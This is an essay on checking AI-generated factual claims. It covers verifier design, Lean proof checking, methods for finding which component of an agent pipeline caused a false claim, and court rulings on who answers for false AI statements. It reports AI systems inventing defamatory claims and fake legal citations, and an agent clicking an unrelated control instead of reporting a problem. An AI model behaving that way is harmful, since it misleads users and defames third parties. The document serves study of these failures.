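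Newer models still share errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models, some of them from 2026, on ten benchmarks. They scored how often two models gave the same wrong answer beyond what chance would produce, given how often each model was wrong and how tempting each question's wrong answers were. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. They also measured how similar the models' writing patterns were, using how much further two texts shrink when compressed together. Pairs with the most similar patterns averaged 0.167, and those with the least similar averaged 0.086. Similarity in the meaning of the models' answers made almost no difference.

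These seemingly low scores understate the problem for a verifier because the correction removes agreement on wrong answers that most models are prone to give, and a verifier is likely to share those errors. The study also doesn't establish whether choosing models with different writing patterns would make a better combination.

A verifier can repeat the writer's mistake because it relies on the same evidence, even if it doesn't share the writer's beliefs. If it reads only the paragraph behind the invented comparison, it will miss the note on seasonal adjustment just as the writer did, whichever company trained it. Having the verifier run its own search or read the whole document may therefore help more than changing the model.

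### Rules, models and systems that use both

Ordinary software can check some claims without a language model. It can test whether a link works, whether a quotation appears in the cited document, whether a number matches a database field, or whether a calculation is correct. Supporters of these rule-based checks point out that the same input always gets the same verdict, and an engineer can see which rule produced it. If the rule is wrong, they can fix it and know what the change will affect. When a language model rejects a true claim, the explanation it writes may have little to do with why it rejected the claim.

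The case for using models as verifiers is that most claims in ordinary prose don't match any rule. For example, no exact test can determine whether a report "warns of" a recession or merely mentions one. Rules written to catch known kinds of falsehood also miss new ones, so a claim that triggers no rule has not been verified. The safest design gives such claims their own label, such as "unresolved", instead of letting them through by default.

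Upadhyay and colleagues compared methods for checking claims about DBpedia, a knowledge graph built from Wikipedia. A conventional classifier with 29 hand-designed features, such as the number of facts surrounding each entity, classified 66.5% of claims correctly. BERT, a small language model from 2018, scored 92.7% when given the claim and the facts as text. The gap was widest for negated claims, where the conventional classifier scored 41.1%, worse than a coin toss, and BERT scored 91.7%.

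This is good evidence that the meaning of a claim is hard to capture in hand-made features, but we can learn little from it about exact rules. An exact rule can check whether a county's unemployment rate was 4.1% by comparing the claimed number with the stored one, while a count of the facts around the county can't settle that.

A hybrid verifier can use a rule or a lookup where one applies and leave the rest to a model. *Hybrid Fact-Checking that Integrates Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models, and Search-Based Retrieval* (Kolli, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that first finds the people, places and things a claim names. It fetches the facts directly linked to them in DBpedia and keeps the five most relevant. A language model then labels the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. If information is lacking, the system searches the web using several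 rewordings of the claim. About 23% of claims needed this search.

The team tested the system on 1,000 claims from FEVER, a standard fact-checking dataset. The table shows the results with GPT-4o mini as the judge throughout.

| Evidence | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge graph only | 94.4% | 73.4% |
| Web only | 91.2% | 90.8% |
| Knowledge graph, then web | 92.0% | 91.6% |

The knowledge graph gave reliable verdicts but did not cover many claims. Adding it to web search raised accuracy by only about a point, so its main advantages are that it avoids most web searches and links each of its verdicts to a specific fact. But the system checks the graph first and never searches the web if it finds a verdict there, so an outdated entry in the graph goes uncorrected.

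FEVER labels all 1,000 claims as either true or false. When Kolli and colleagues included claims that FEVER labels as lacking enough information, accuracy dropped from 93% to 70%. They argue that many of those labels are wrong, and for more than 70% of a sample of 150 such claims, at least one human annotator agreed that the evidence was sufficient. But they sampled only claims for which the system had consistently found evidence, so the result doesn't show how the system handles claims that have none. They acknowledge that the system has no proper way to handle those claims. A verifier in a real product would constantly receive such claims, such as "this is a good time to look for work".

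Calculations suit this division of labour especially well. *T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) has small models check solutions to maths problems in two stages. The model writes a short program to test the calculations, and the system discards any solution that fails. A scoring model then ranks the rest. With this method, a 1-billion-parameter model that could choose among many attempts beat an 8-billion-parameter one on a standard maths test.

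Kang and colleagues also proved that, to check sums without a tool, a model must memorise an amount of information that grows with the cube of the largest number, whereas with a tool it need not memorise any. The proof assumes that the tool always gives the right verdict, but in practice the model writes the program and may write the wrong one.

### When the checker is a proof assistant

Mathematics has the strictest verifiers. In the programming language Lean, an author writes a theorem as a formal statement, followed by a proof in which every step must obey fixed logical rules. *Lecture 14* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes Lean's kernel as a small trusted program that checks proofs from untrusted sources. It applies the same rules to a proof from a professor as to one from a language model that often guesses. In the formula, r is very close to 1, and the writer's false beliefs can't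 affect the verdict. The kernel has had a bug that could let a false proof through, but such bugs are rare and people can look for them in one small program.

The kernel checks the proof against the formal statement, but somebody still has to check that the statement matches what the author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. A careless version states that no natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. This is false in Lean because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

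That mistake would be noticed, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes the statement too weak might go unnoticed. If the author had stated the theorem only for n = 3 and positive numbers, Lean would accept a proof of this much easier theorem, and a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could think the full result had been proved.

Reading the statement can be a lot of work. The company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, according to Xena, and the post's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked all the definitions for the exceptional groups. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

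A paper can come with a formal proof that doesn't cover its main result, as OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026 shows. Around 45% of the papers came with Lean code. Xena counts 290 results with code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper sets out to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper, so the code does not check the conjecture itself. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem, so a reader who assumed it did would be responsible for that mistake.

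OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. Proof checkers catch sign errors, and this one also affected the other two papers, whose own reasoning may have been sound.

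A formal check can also cover the most important result and leave out others. In December 2026 OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, arguing that a space can have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. One such space would disprove the conjecture, and according to a public build report, Lean accepted a proof for one. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the papers go further and state that infinitely many exist. A "checked in Lean" label should therefore come with the exact statement that Lean checked.

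Few claims outside mathematics and software can be proved this way, but the same gap appears whenever a system translates a sentence into something a machine can test. For example, software might check "below the state average" by comparing two numbers, and it can compare them correctly even if they are the wrong numbers. Someone who knows how the statistics office adjusts its rates has to judge whether they are the right ones, and that person needs to see the comparison the software ran as well as the finished sentence.

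## Finding the component that caused a false claim

When a false claim gets past the verifier, somebody has to decide what to repair. The invented comparison, "below the state average", involved a database, a retriever, a language model and a verifier, and the sentence would read the same whichever of them had gone wrong. Correcting one component's output and seeing whether the claim changes is a better way to find the fault than looking through the log for the first odd step. The log method is unreliable because systems recover from some early errors, and a later step can look wrong only because it built on a bad one.

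### A test for fault

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined this test for teams of agents. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run τ in which component i made a mistake at step t. Replace the mistake with a correct action, keep everything before it, and let everything after it adjust. The mistake is a "decisive error" if the new run τ′ succeeds:

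Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

For a single claim, this means a component is at fault if correcting its output and letting the rest of the system respond would have made the claim true. In the invented example, an engineer would add the missing note on seasonal adjustment to the retriever's output and run the model again. If the model now looks up the unadjusted state rate and writes "above", the retriever was at fault. If the model still writes "below", the engineer should test the model next.

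One rerun proves little, since a model can write different things from the same input. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) therefore reruns the system many times, compares how often the bad outcome occurs, and reports a confidence interval.

### Hard cases

Two errors can each be enough to make a claim false. Suppose the database had returned last year's county rate, 3.6%, instead of 4.1%, and the model had again used the adjusted state rate of 4.3% instead of 3.9%. Correcting only the county rate gives 4.1 against 4.3, and correcting only the state rate gives 3.6 against 3.9, so the model would still write "below" either way. A test that corrects one error at a time would therefore identify neither as the cause. Looking for the smallest set of corrections that makes the claim true solves this problem, and here that set contains both.

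Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, turn this into a score. A component's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the total number of outputs in the smallest such set and any others that the test has to hold fixed. Each error in the example scores ½. If a claim is false only because two errors occurred together, correcting either one is enough, and each scores 1. The scores don't have to add up to 1. They help an engineer, who has to make both repairs in the first case but can choose the easier one in the second. Shah instead uses Shapley values, which average each step's effect over all combinations of the others. These divide the blame equally in both cases, so they don't show this difference.

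Researchers disagree about which component to blame when a later step should have caught an early error. Zhang and colleagues blame the component that made the earliest decisive error, which is usually the one that introduced the falsehood. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, blame the verifier if its job was to catch that kind of error, because the system could still have recovered until the verifier missed it. The same log can get a different label under each rule. Du and Chen report that in 58.7% of the failures Zhang and colleagues collected, a component such as a verifier or orchestrator (the agent that directs the others) let the decisive error pass and was not the labelled culprit.

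It seems best to record the original error and the missed check separately, since they need different repairs. The correction test supports this, because a verifier that can only delete claims could not have corrected the false one.

A correct component can also receive a bad request. If the model's database query doesn't ask for unadjusted rates, the database may return an adjusted rate. Replacing that result with 3.9% would make the comparison true, so a careless version of the test would wrongly identify the database as the cause. An output should count as correct if it is correct for the input the component received. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) uses this rule, attributing an error to a step only if the step had valid inputs and still produced a wrong output.

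Sometimes both components are at fault. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an orchestrator that told a web-browsing agent to click on a control that didn't exist. The agent clicked on an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem, much as Data Commons returned related figures when it lacked the right ones.

A false claim may also be no component's fault, for example if the statistics office published a wrong figure and the system reported it accurately. Model judges seem bad at reaching this conclusion. Du and Chen gave them simulated robot accidents that nobody had caused, and the judges named a culprit in every run, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. These judges were older open models, so newer ones may do better.

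### How small error rates add up

If a system takes four steps, each succeeds 95% of the time, and all must succeed, the chance of a correct result is

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

Suppose an answer is correct only if four independent steps all succeed, and each succeeds 95% of the time. Nearly one answer in five will be wrong, although every component looks reliable in its own tests. With ten steps, only about 60% of answers will be correct. For four steps to produce correct answers 95% of the time, each would have to succeed about 98.7% of the time.

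This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the system never recovers from them. If errors were independent, about 92% of the failed four-step runs would contain only one, and correcting one step at a time would usually be enough to find it. But one error often causes others. For instance, a wrong entity in the first search leads to a wrong query in the second.

The success rate is higher than 81% if the system can recover from some of its errors. *When Failures Propagate* (Pothuru, Setty and Vidra, 2026) changed a fact in the text that search agents had retrieved, then let the agents continue. They still reached the right answer 71% of the time when the change came at the first step, 70% at the second and 27% at the third. A four-step system that recovered from 70% of the errors in its first three steps would succeed about 91% of the time. But these agents could find the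 true fact by searching again, because the experiment altered only the retrieved copy. If the source itself were wrong, another search would return the same error.

### Doctor-RAG's order of diagnosis

Rerunning every step is expensive, so it helps to have a likely suspect first. Jiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doctor-RAG*, set out a fixed order of questions for agents that alternate between searching and reasoning:

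1. **Format:** Is the answer right but in the wrong form? If so, only the final wording needs repair.
2. **Evidence:** If the answer is wrong, did the retrieved text contain the facts needed for the right one?
3. **Query:** If it didn't, did the query name the right things and ask for something specific? If not, the error is in the query and the reasoning that led to it.
4. **Retriever:** If the query was good, the retriever failed to find the evidence.
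5. **Reasoning:** If the evidence was sufficient, the model misused it, and the error is at the first reasoning step that went wrong.

If there are several errors, the earliest one determines the diagnosis.

One example in the Doctor-RAG paper asks which is further south in China, Pulandian District or Kaiyuan in Liaoning. The agent answered "Kaiyuan, Liaoning", which is the wrong place, so the problem isn't the format. The retrieved documents put Pulandian in the south of Liaoning province and Kaiyuan in the northeast. That is enough to answer the question, so the fault lies in the reasoning rather than the queries or the retriever. Doctor-RAG kept the documents, redid the reasoning from the first faulty step, and got the right answer without another search. The repair also served as a correction test, since changing only the reasoning was enough to fix the answer.

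The invented unemployment comparison is harder to classify. The format was fine and the evidence was insufficient, so the classification depends on the query. The error belongs to the model that wrote the query if a good query has to specify the unadjusted rate, and to the retriever if "state unemployment rate, March" was specific enough. The five questions don't settle this, so the designer has to decide what each component must provide to the others. There is also no category for a false source, but a web page with the wrong rate would probably count as a retriever error, because the retrieved text would lack the facts needed for the right answer.

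Jiao and colleagues had a large model, Qwen3.5-Plus, label failed runs in this way, and trained models with 8 billion parameters to imitate it. The small models agreed with the large one on 81.3% of 3,131 failures. Agreement was 95% for format errors and 89% for retriever errors, but only 71% for reasoning errors and 62% for bad queries. These figures measure how well the small models imitated the large model, not how often its labels were correct.

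Repairs offer a more direct check. Doctor-RAG fixed 22.1% of the failures on which the two models agreed and 10.5% of the others. This gap may overstate the value of an accurate diagnosis, because failures that are hard to diagnose may also be hard to repair. Doctor-RAG also retried the repair on 587 misdiagnosed failures, and succeeded on 17.2% with the small model's label and 19.8% with the large one's. Most of these disagreements were about whether to blame the query or the retriever, and the repairs for those two are similar.

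### Planting an error and looking for it

To test whether a diagnosis is right, researchers need failures with a known cause. Pothuru and colleagues built a benchmark of such failures, AgenticRAG-FP, in August 2026. They planted an error at one step of a search agent's run, let the agent continue from there, and kept the runs that ended in a wrong answer. They then tested whether each diagnostic method could identify the step with the planted error.

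In one case, the question asked for the president of the country that set up a Commission on Truth and Friendship with the birth country of Satyo Husodo. The agent originally found that Husodo was born in Indonesia, that the other country was East Timor, and that its president was Francisco Guterres. The researchers replaced "East Timor" with "Chris Harrison" at the second step, and the agent ended up reporting that the president's name was not provided. Four methods tried to find the error:

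- **Coverage** checks each step's documents for words from the right final answer and names the first step with too few. It named step one.
- **A model judge** reads the whole run. It named step three.
- **Repair with later steps frozen** restores the clean documents at one step, leaves the later documents as they were, and asks for a new answer. It correctly named step two.
- **Repair with later steps rerun** restores one step and lets the agent continue from there. It named step one.

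The table shows the share of failures in which each method identified the right step. The first three columns cover obvious errors, such as missing or irrelevant documents, and the last three cover changed facts. The number of failures is in brackets.

| Method | Obvious, step 1 (43) | Obvious, step 2 (36) | Obvious, step 3 (21) | Fact, step 1 (91) | Fact, step 2 (51) | Fact, step 3 (35) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
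| Coverage | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Model judge | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Repair, later steps frozen | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.59 | Not tested |
| Repair, later steps rerun | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 0.92 | 0.14 | Not tested |

Coverage scored 0.91 on obvious errors at the first step only because it selected the first step in 96% of all failures. A rule that always selected the first step would have scored 1.00 on those errors. The first search in a multi-step question rarely finds the final answer, so it nearly always fails the coverage check, whether or not anything went wrong. Pothuru and colleagues adapted the coverage method from Doctor-RAG's idea of checking the evidence, but they did not test Doctor-RAG's trained diagnosis model, so the result is little evidence about that model.

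For changed facts at step two, frozen repair found 30 of the 51 errors and the judge found 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Rerunning the later steps found only seven, which is surprising, because the definition of fault requires leaving the rest of the system free to respond. This method probably found so few because it tried step one first and stopped as soon as a repair produced the right answer. Restarting from step one made the agent repeat step two with clean documents, which removed the planted error, so the method attributed the error to step one.

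Shah identified the same problem and proposed choosing the latest step at which a fresh attempt still makes a measurable difference. The definition provides another safeguard because it calls for correcting only actual mistakes. Step one of the East Timor run contained no mistake, so a success after restarting there shouldn't count against that step.

All four methods also received the right answer to the question. An engineer investigating a complaint may have that answer, but a system that monitors itself usually won't, so the methods would probably score lower in self-monitoring. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and stronger judges might find more errors.

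### Locating failures in teams of agents

When a run is longer and involves several agents, many more steps could have caused the failure. Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems in the Who&When dataset, and three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the agent and step responsible for each. The table compares the best results in that study with two from 2026.

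| Study | Failures | Material available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 184, from 127 systems | Agents' outputs | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | 220, from 3 systems | Full record, right answer | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | The same 220 | Full record, right answer, reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | The same 220 | Full record, reruns | 60.6% | 27.6% |
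| Liao and colleagues | 58 from Who&When, one hand-built system | Agents' outputs | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Liao and colleagues | 126 from Who&When, automatically built systems | Agents' outputs | 66.7% | 50.0% |

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest method, which traces information backwards from the wrong answer. It marks where each error began, spread or disappeared, selects up to four possible causes, and has a model judge whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure. This is clearly better than asking a model to read the log, which found the right step less than 10% of the time on the hand-built system. But it beat the previous best method there by 3.45 percentage points, or two of the 58 failures. Random guessing scores 19% on automatically built systems, which also makes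 the 50% result there less impressive.

The labels may be as much of a problem as the methods. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the Who&When failures and found the label uncertain in 14. GPT-5 matched 53% of the clear labels and 7% of the uncertain ones. Many of the uncertain runs contained several separate attempts at the task, each with its own error. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who independently labeled 289 runs disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept writing code first.

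In and colleagues conclude that models are much better at this task than earlier scores suggest, because benchmarks mark reasonable answers as wrong. They are probably right that accepting only one answer is too strict, though accepting several also makes the task easier.

The *DoVer* method avoids the labels. It proposes a faulty step, edits the orchestrator's plan or instructions at that point, and reruns the system to see if the task succeeds. With one agent team, this turned 18% to 28% of failures into successes, depending on the dataset. Ma and colleagues also found that several different edits could each repair the same failure. An engineer who wants a working system can use any of them, so finding a repair that works is more useful than agreeing on a single cause.

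### What the logs must record

No method can test a correction if the log doesn't show what each component received. Chen and colleagues judged that at least 21% of the Who&When failures could not be reliably diagnosed from the agents' outputs alone. In their own tests, a model found the right step 30% of the time with the complete record, and 17% of the time without the inputs and the description of the system.

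For the invented comparison, an engineer would need these records:

| Record | What it can settle |
|---|---|
| The model's complete input at each call, including instructions hidden from the user | Whether the model had the note on seasonal adjustment |
| Every query, with its arguments, result and any error | Whether the model asked for the unadjusted state rate |
| The passages returned, and a dated copy of the whole document | Whether the note existed and the retriever left it out |
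| The verifier's evidence and verdict | Whether the verifier could have caught the error |
| The versions of the model, instructions and search index | Whether a rerun tests the same system |

Systems often don't keep the whole document. Without it, the engineer can see that the model didn't have the note, but not that the retriever could have found it.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a review of 90 studies, that a long log can still lack the necessary evidence. Logs often omit the link between a claim and the result it came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) notes that few log formats record claims, searches, tool results and messages between agents together. In Du and Chen's design, every message lists the earlier messages it acts on and carries a digital signature, so nobody can alter it unnoticed. The signature proves who wrote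 the list but not that the list is true, so important links still need a correction test.

Repeating a run exactly is often impossible. Shah notes that models hosted by a provider can give different outputs even at their least random setting, whereas a model on a local machine with a fixed random seed can repeat a run. *NovaFabric* (2026) therefore distinguishes reconstructing a run from its records from rerunning the agent with the same inputs. An engineer needs the reconstruction to establish what happened, and reruns to estimate what a correction would have changed. The reruns should use the saved documents, because the web page may have changed since the complaint. They also need simulated versions of tools that send emails or make payments, because otherwise each test would send the email or make the payment again.

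## Who answers for a false claim: provider, source or user

Logs and reruns can show an engineer which component to repair, but not who owes the reader a correction or compensation, because the components often belong to different companies. For the invented comparison, "below the state average", one company may have trained the model, another may supply the search index, and a third may run the service under its own name. The statistics office published both rates, and a careers adviser may have read the sentence aloud to a client. Each of these parties can truthfully point to something another party did.

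### Many hands and the responsibility gap

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about government. So many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. Blaming whoever is at the top is often unfair, and blaming the whole organisation lets its members avoid blame. Thompson proposed judging each person's part instead, by asking whether the outcome depended on something they did or failed to do, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

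In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum examined the problem of assigning responsibility for software failures. She observed that people make it worse by treating bugs as inevitable and by blaming the computer, and that companies claim ownership of their programs but disclaim liability for them.

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines leave a "responsibility gap". He thought it fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they could predict and control its behaviour. The maker of a learning machine doesn't write the rules it follows, and the operator can't foresee what it will do in a new situation. So nobody meets the condition, and he concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that no one can fairly be held responsible for some of the harm they do.

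A common argument for holding the provider responsible is that it knows its chatbot will write some false sentences, even if it can't predict which ones. It also controls whether to release the chatbot, what to connect it to and which questions it may answer. Nissenbaum proposed strict liability, under which a producer pays for harm even if it wasn't careless. This compensates the victim and gives the producer a reason to prevent errors, although a company will sometimes pay for an error that no reasonable precaution would have stopped.

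Neither reply shows that anyone deserves blame for a particular sentence. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) therefore divide the responsibility gap into several, separating culpability from the duties to explain what happened and to prevent harm. For factual claims, the gap in blame seems real but fairly unimportant. Someone harmed by a false claim mostly needs it corrected and the damage paid for, and a company can do both even if it doesn't deserve blame.

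### Whose statement it is

Deciding who must correct a claim is easier if somebody has asserted it. The philosopher Robert Brandom developed an influential account on which asserting something means committing to defend it if challenged or else withdraw it. A language model can produce the words of a defence or a retraction, but nobody can hold it to either. So if anyone has asserted what the model wrote, it is someone other than the model.

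Philip Nickel proposed the second option in 2013 under the name "proxy speech". A machine can compose an original message, while law or convention makes a separate person or organisation responsible for it. For example, passengers treat a railway's automatic announcement that "the train leaves from platform 4" as the company's word, even though no employee chose the sentence.

It is hard to identify the principal when the machine also passes on other people's statements. If a service writes "according to the state's table, the rate was 4.1%", the statistics office asserts the figure, and the service asserts only that the table contains it. If the service adds that the county was below the state average, which no office ever stated, only the service can have asserted that. Much of the recent litigation in Germany is about how to distinguish a service's own claims from those it passes on.

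### The Munich decision

In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the word "Betrugsmasche" (scam) to a search for the Munich publisher's shop Verlagshaus24. The resulting AI Overview began with "Yes" and stated that the shop was known for dubious business practices. It described supposed subscription traps and name changes, and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. A search six days later gave a similar answer. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning that was about a different business and did not mention the publisher.

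The publisher and a related company complained on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to the address they had used and pointed them to an online form. They filled it in, but a search on 10 February still produced much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

The companies went to court, and on 28 May a regional court (Landgericht, or LG) ordered Google to stop making most of the claims. The judgment, LG München I (2026), sets a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Google had argued that it merely displayed other people's information automatically. Under German law, a search engine that lists links is an indirect participant and must act only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation.

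The court rejected this because the overview had its own wording, structure and advice, and above all because it contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. No source connected the publisher with the dubious business. The court attributed the statement to Google because Google had introduced the system and alone could influence its algorithms.

Google's other main argument was that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. LG München I replied that the possibility of disproving a statement by further research does not normally excuse whoever made it. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper front pages, because many people read only the headline. The overview was complete in itself and gave no warning that it might be unreliable. The judges added that if users really had to check every link, the feature would lose much of its point. (Whether people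 do open the sources is a question for the division of oversight.)

The judges also explained why the older protection for search engines did not extend to overviews. The internet would be unusable without search engines, so courts avoid requiring them to make checks they can't perform. But links alone are enough to make the internet usable, and Google can compare an overview with the pages behind it without contacting whoever wrote them. The court left open whether the duty to make this comparison begins only after a complaint, because Google had received one and had not made the comparison.

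One passage in LG München I resembles a legal version of Matthias's problem. The publisher couldn't sue the linked websites, because they had never made the claims. If Google only had to act on obvious violations, a person harmed by a false statement that took some work to disprove would have nobody to sue. The court saw this gap as a reason to choose a different rule, whereas Matthias thought such gaps were a consequence of the technology.

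The judgment also fits the idea of proxy speech, although it held Google responsible for a statement that it hardly treated as Google's opinion. The judges gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because an algorithm had produced the overview, which did not express anyone's conviction.

Google also had to show that the most damaging factual claims were true. It offered complaints from review sites, but the court found that unverified reviews by unknown users proved little. The court also noted that Google had not shown that it or its AI had checked the reviews.

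Two of the publisher's requests failed. One concerned an alleged collaboration with a debt collector. The court did not consider the allegation damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publisher had not disproved it. The other concerned the claim that the publisher sold subscriptions by dubious means. The judges held that this was at most an opinion readers might form for themselves, and that a court can ban an implied message only if it is a factual claim that readers are bound to infer. That is a strict limit for anyone misled by a set of true sentences. Applying it here was also odd, because the first overview, as the judgment reproduces it, ends with nearly the same words as the disputed claim, though it applies them to the "scam" and not directly to the publisher.

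A court of first instance issued this interim injunction under German law. It orders Google to stop but awards no damages, and the judges relied on sworn statements and documents without a full trial. Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, reported that the ruling was not final and that Google would appeal. Google told MediaPost that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" (*Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims*). No appeal outcome seems to have been published by early December 2026.

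### Disagreement in Berlin

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took nearly the opposite view of the same product. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected to AI answers that named cheaper imitations of its brands. The court rejected the application, holding that a reasonably attentive user recognises the text as a new format for search results and doesn't expect Google to create its own content. It also held that Google does not steer the content of the answers, which depends on what third parties have published.

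*KI Flash* (2026), a note from the law firm SKW Schwarz, argues that the rulings need not conflict. The answers in the Berlin case largely kept to the search results, while the overviews in the Munich case invented connections and gave advice. The legal tests also differed, since a trademark claim succeeds only if Google used the brand in its own commercial communication.

This reconciles the outcomes but not all of the reasoning. LG Berlin II stated that users would understand the text as a summary of other people's content even if it did not expressly refer to its sources. The Munich judges thought readers would take it as a finished answer. Both courts made a factual assumption about ordinary users, and neither judgment cites a survey or experiment to support it.

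Another firm, Grünecker, prefers the Berlin approach in its note *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) and warns that treating every answer as the provider's own could lead to excessive suppression. But most of the other German rulings so far are closer to the Munich approach. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) lists decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that accept liability for AI statements on various legal grounds.

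A court in Aachen has since ordered Google to stop false answers in AI Mode, its conversational search. According to *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026), AI Mode had attributed another professor's criminal conviction and employment disputes to a doctor. The doctor wrote to Google the same day, and Google replied that it would take no action.

### Companies and their own chatbots

A company that puts a chatbot on its own website has an even weaker claim to be a mere conduit. In the Hamm case (judgment published by the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW), a cosmetic clinic's chatbot said, when asked, that the two doctors who ran the clinic were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. In two further answers, it gave them specialist titles that don't exist.

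The clinic's defence combined two arguments, the problem of many hands and the responsibility gap. A contractor had built the chatbot using only texts from the clinic's website, which were correct on this point. The chatbot worked autonomously, and nobody could tell whether the wording of the question, the training data or missing safeguards had caused the error.

The court held that the answers were the clinic's own commercial conduct, because the clinic had chosen to use the chatbot and could control it. After the complaint, the clinic had quickly stopped the false answers by adding an instruction and a filter for the word "Facharzt" (specialist). The judges thought the clinic should have taken these steps before launch, since patients would obviously ask about qualifications. The clinic was also responsible for its contractor. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

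DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) notes that the ruling is consistent with a 2024 Canadian decision. That appears to be *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the chatbot's answer linked to the page that explained this.

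Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was more reliable than another. Moffatt received about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, but it agrees with the Munich decision that linking to a correct source does not excuse a false answer.

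### When the duty falls on the user

American courts have so far given warnings more weight. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT in 2023 to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist soon found that this was wrong and did not publish it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and a Georgia court ruled for the company in May 2025.

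The court gave several independent reasons. ChatGPT had displayed warnings to the journalist that its output could be wrong, so a reasonable reader in that position would not have taken the output as fact. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, let alone that it knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk. He also had no recoverable damages. The court reasoned that holding OpenAI at fault merely for releasing a system that makes mistakes would amount to strict liability.

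The two cases differed in their facts and in the remedies sought, so their outcomes don't show that German law protects people while American law protects companies. The journalist had repeated warnings and access to the lawsuit, while the Munich judges found no warning in the overview. A German court can order someone to stop spreading a falsehood without finding fault, but Walters sought damages, which require fault under American defamation law. OpenAI would have had a harder case to defend if a reader had believed the claim and repeated it.

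Courts hold users responsible when lawyers submit cases invented by AI. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief citing fake court decisions generated by ChatGPT. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and got a false confirmation. The judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for assistance, but professional rules make lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they file. He fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because the lawyers stood by the decisions after the court had questioned whether they existed.

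*Lacey v. State Farm* (2025) shows how several lawyers can contribute to the same false claims. One lawyer used AI tools to draft an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who put its contents into a brief. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist. The court-appointed official ordered the firms to pay about $31,000 between them, so neither avoided responsibility by blaming the other.

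These seemingly inconsistent rules mostly place responsibility on whoever can find the error with the least effort, a test that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed for accidents in 1970. A lawyer can look up a case in minutes and is paid to do it. Google can compare an overview with its sources once, whereas thousands of readers would each have to repeat the work. The publisher could not have prevented the error. The test fits *Moffatt* less well, because the customer could have found the policy with one click, but the airline could have corrected the answer for every customer at once.

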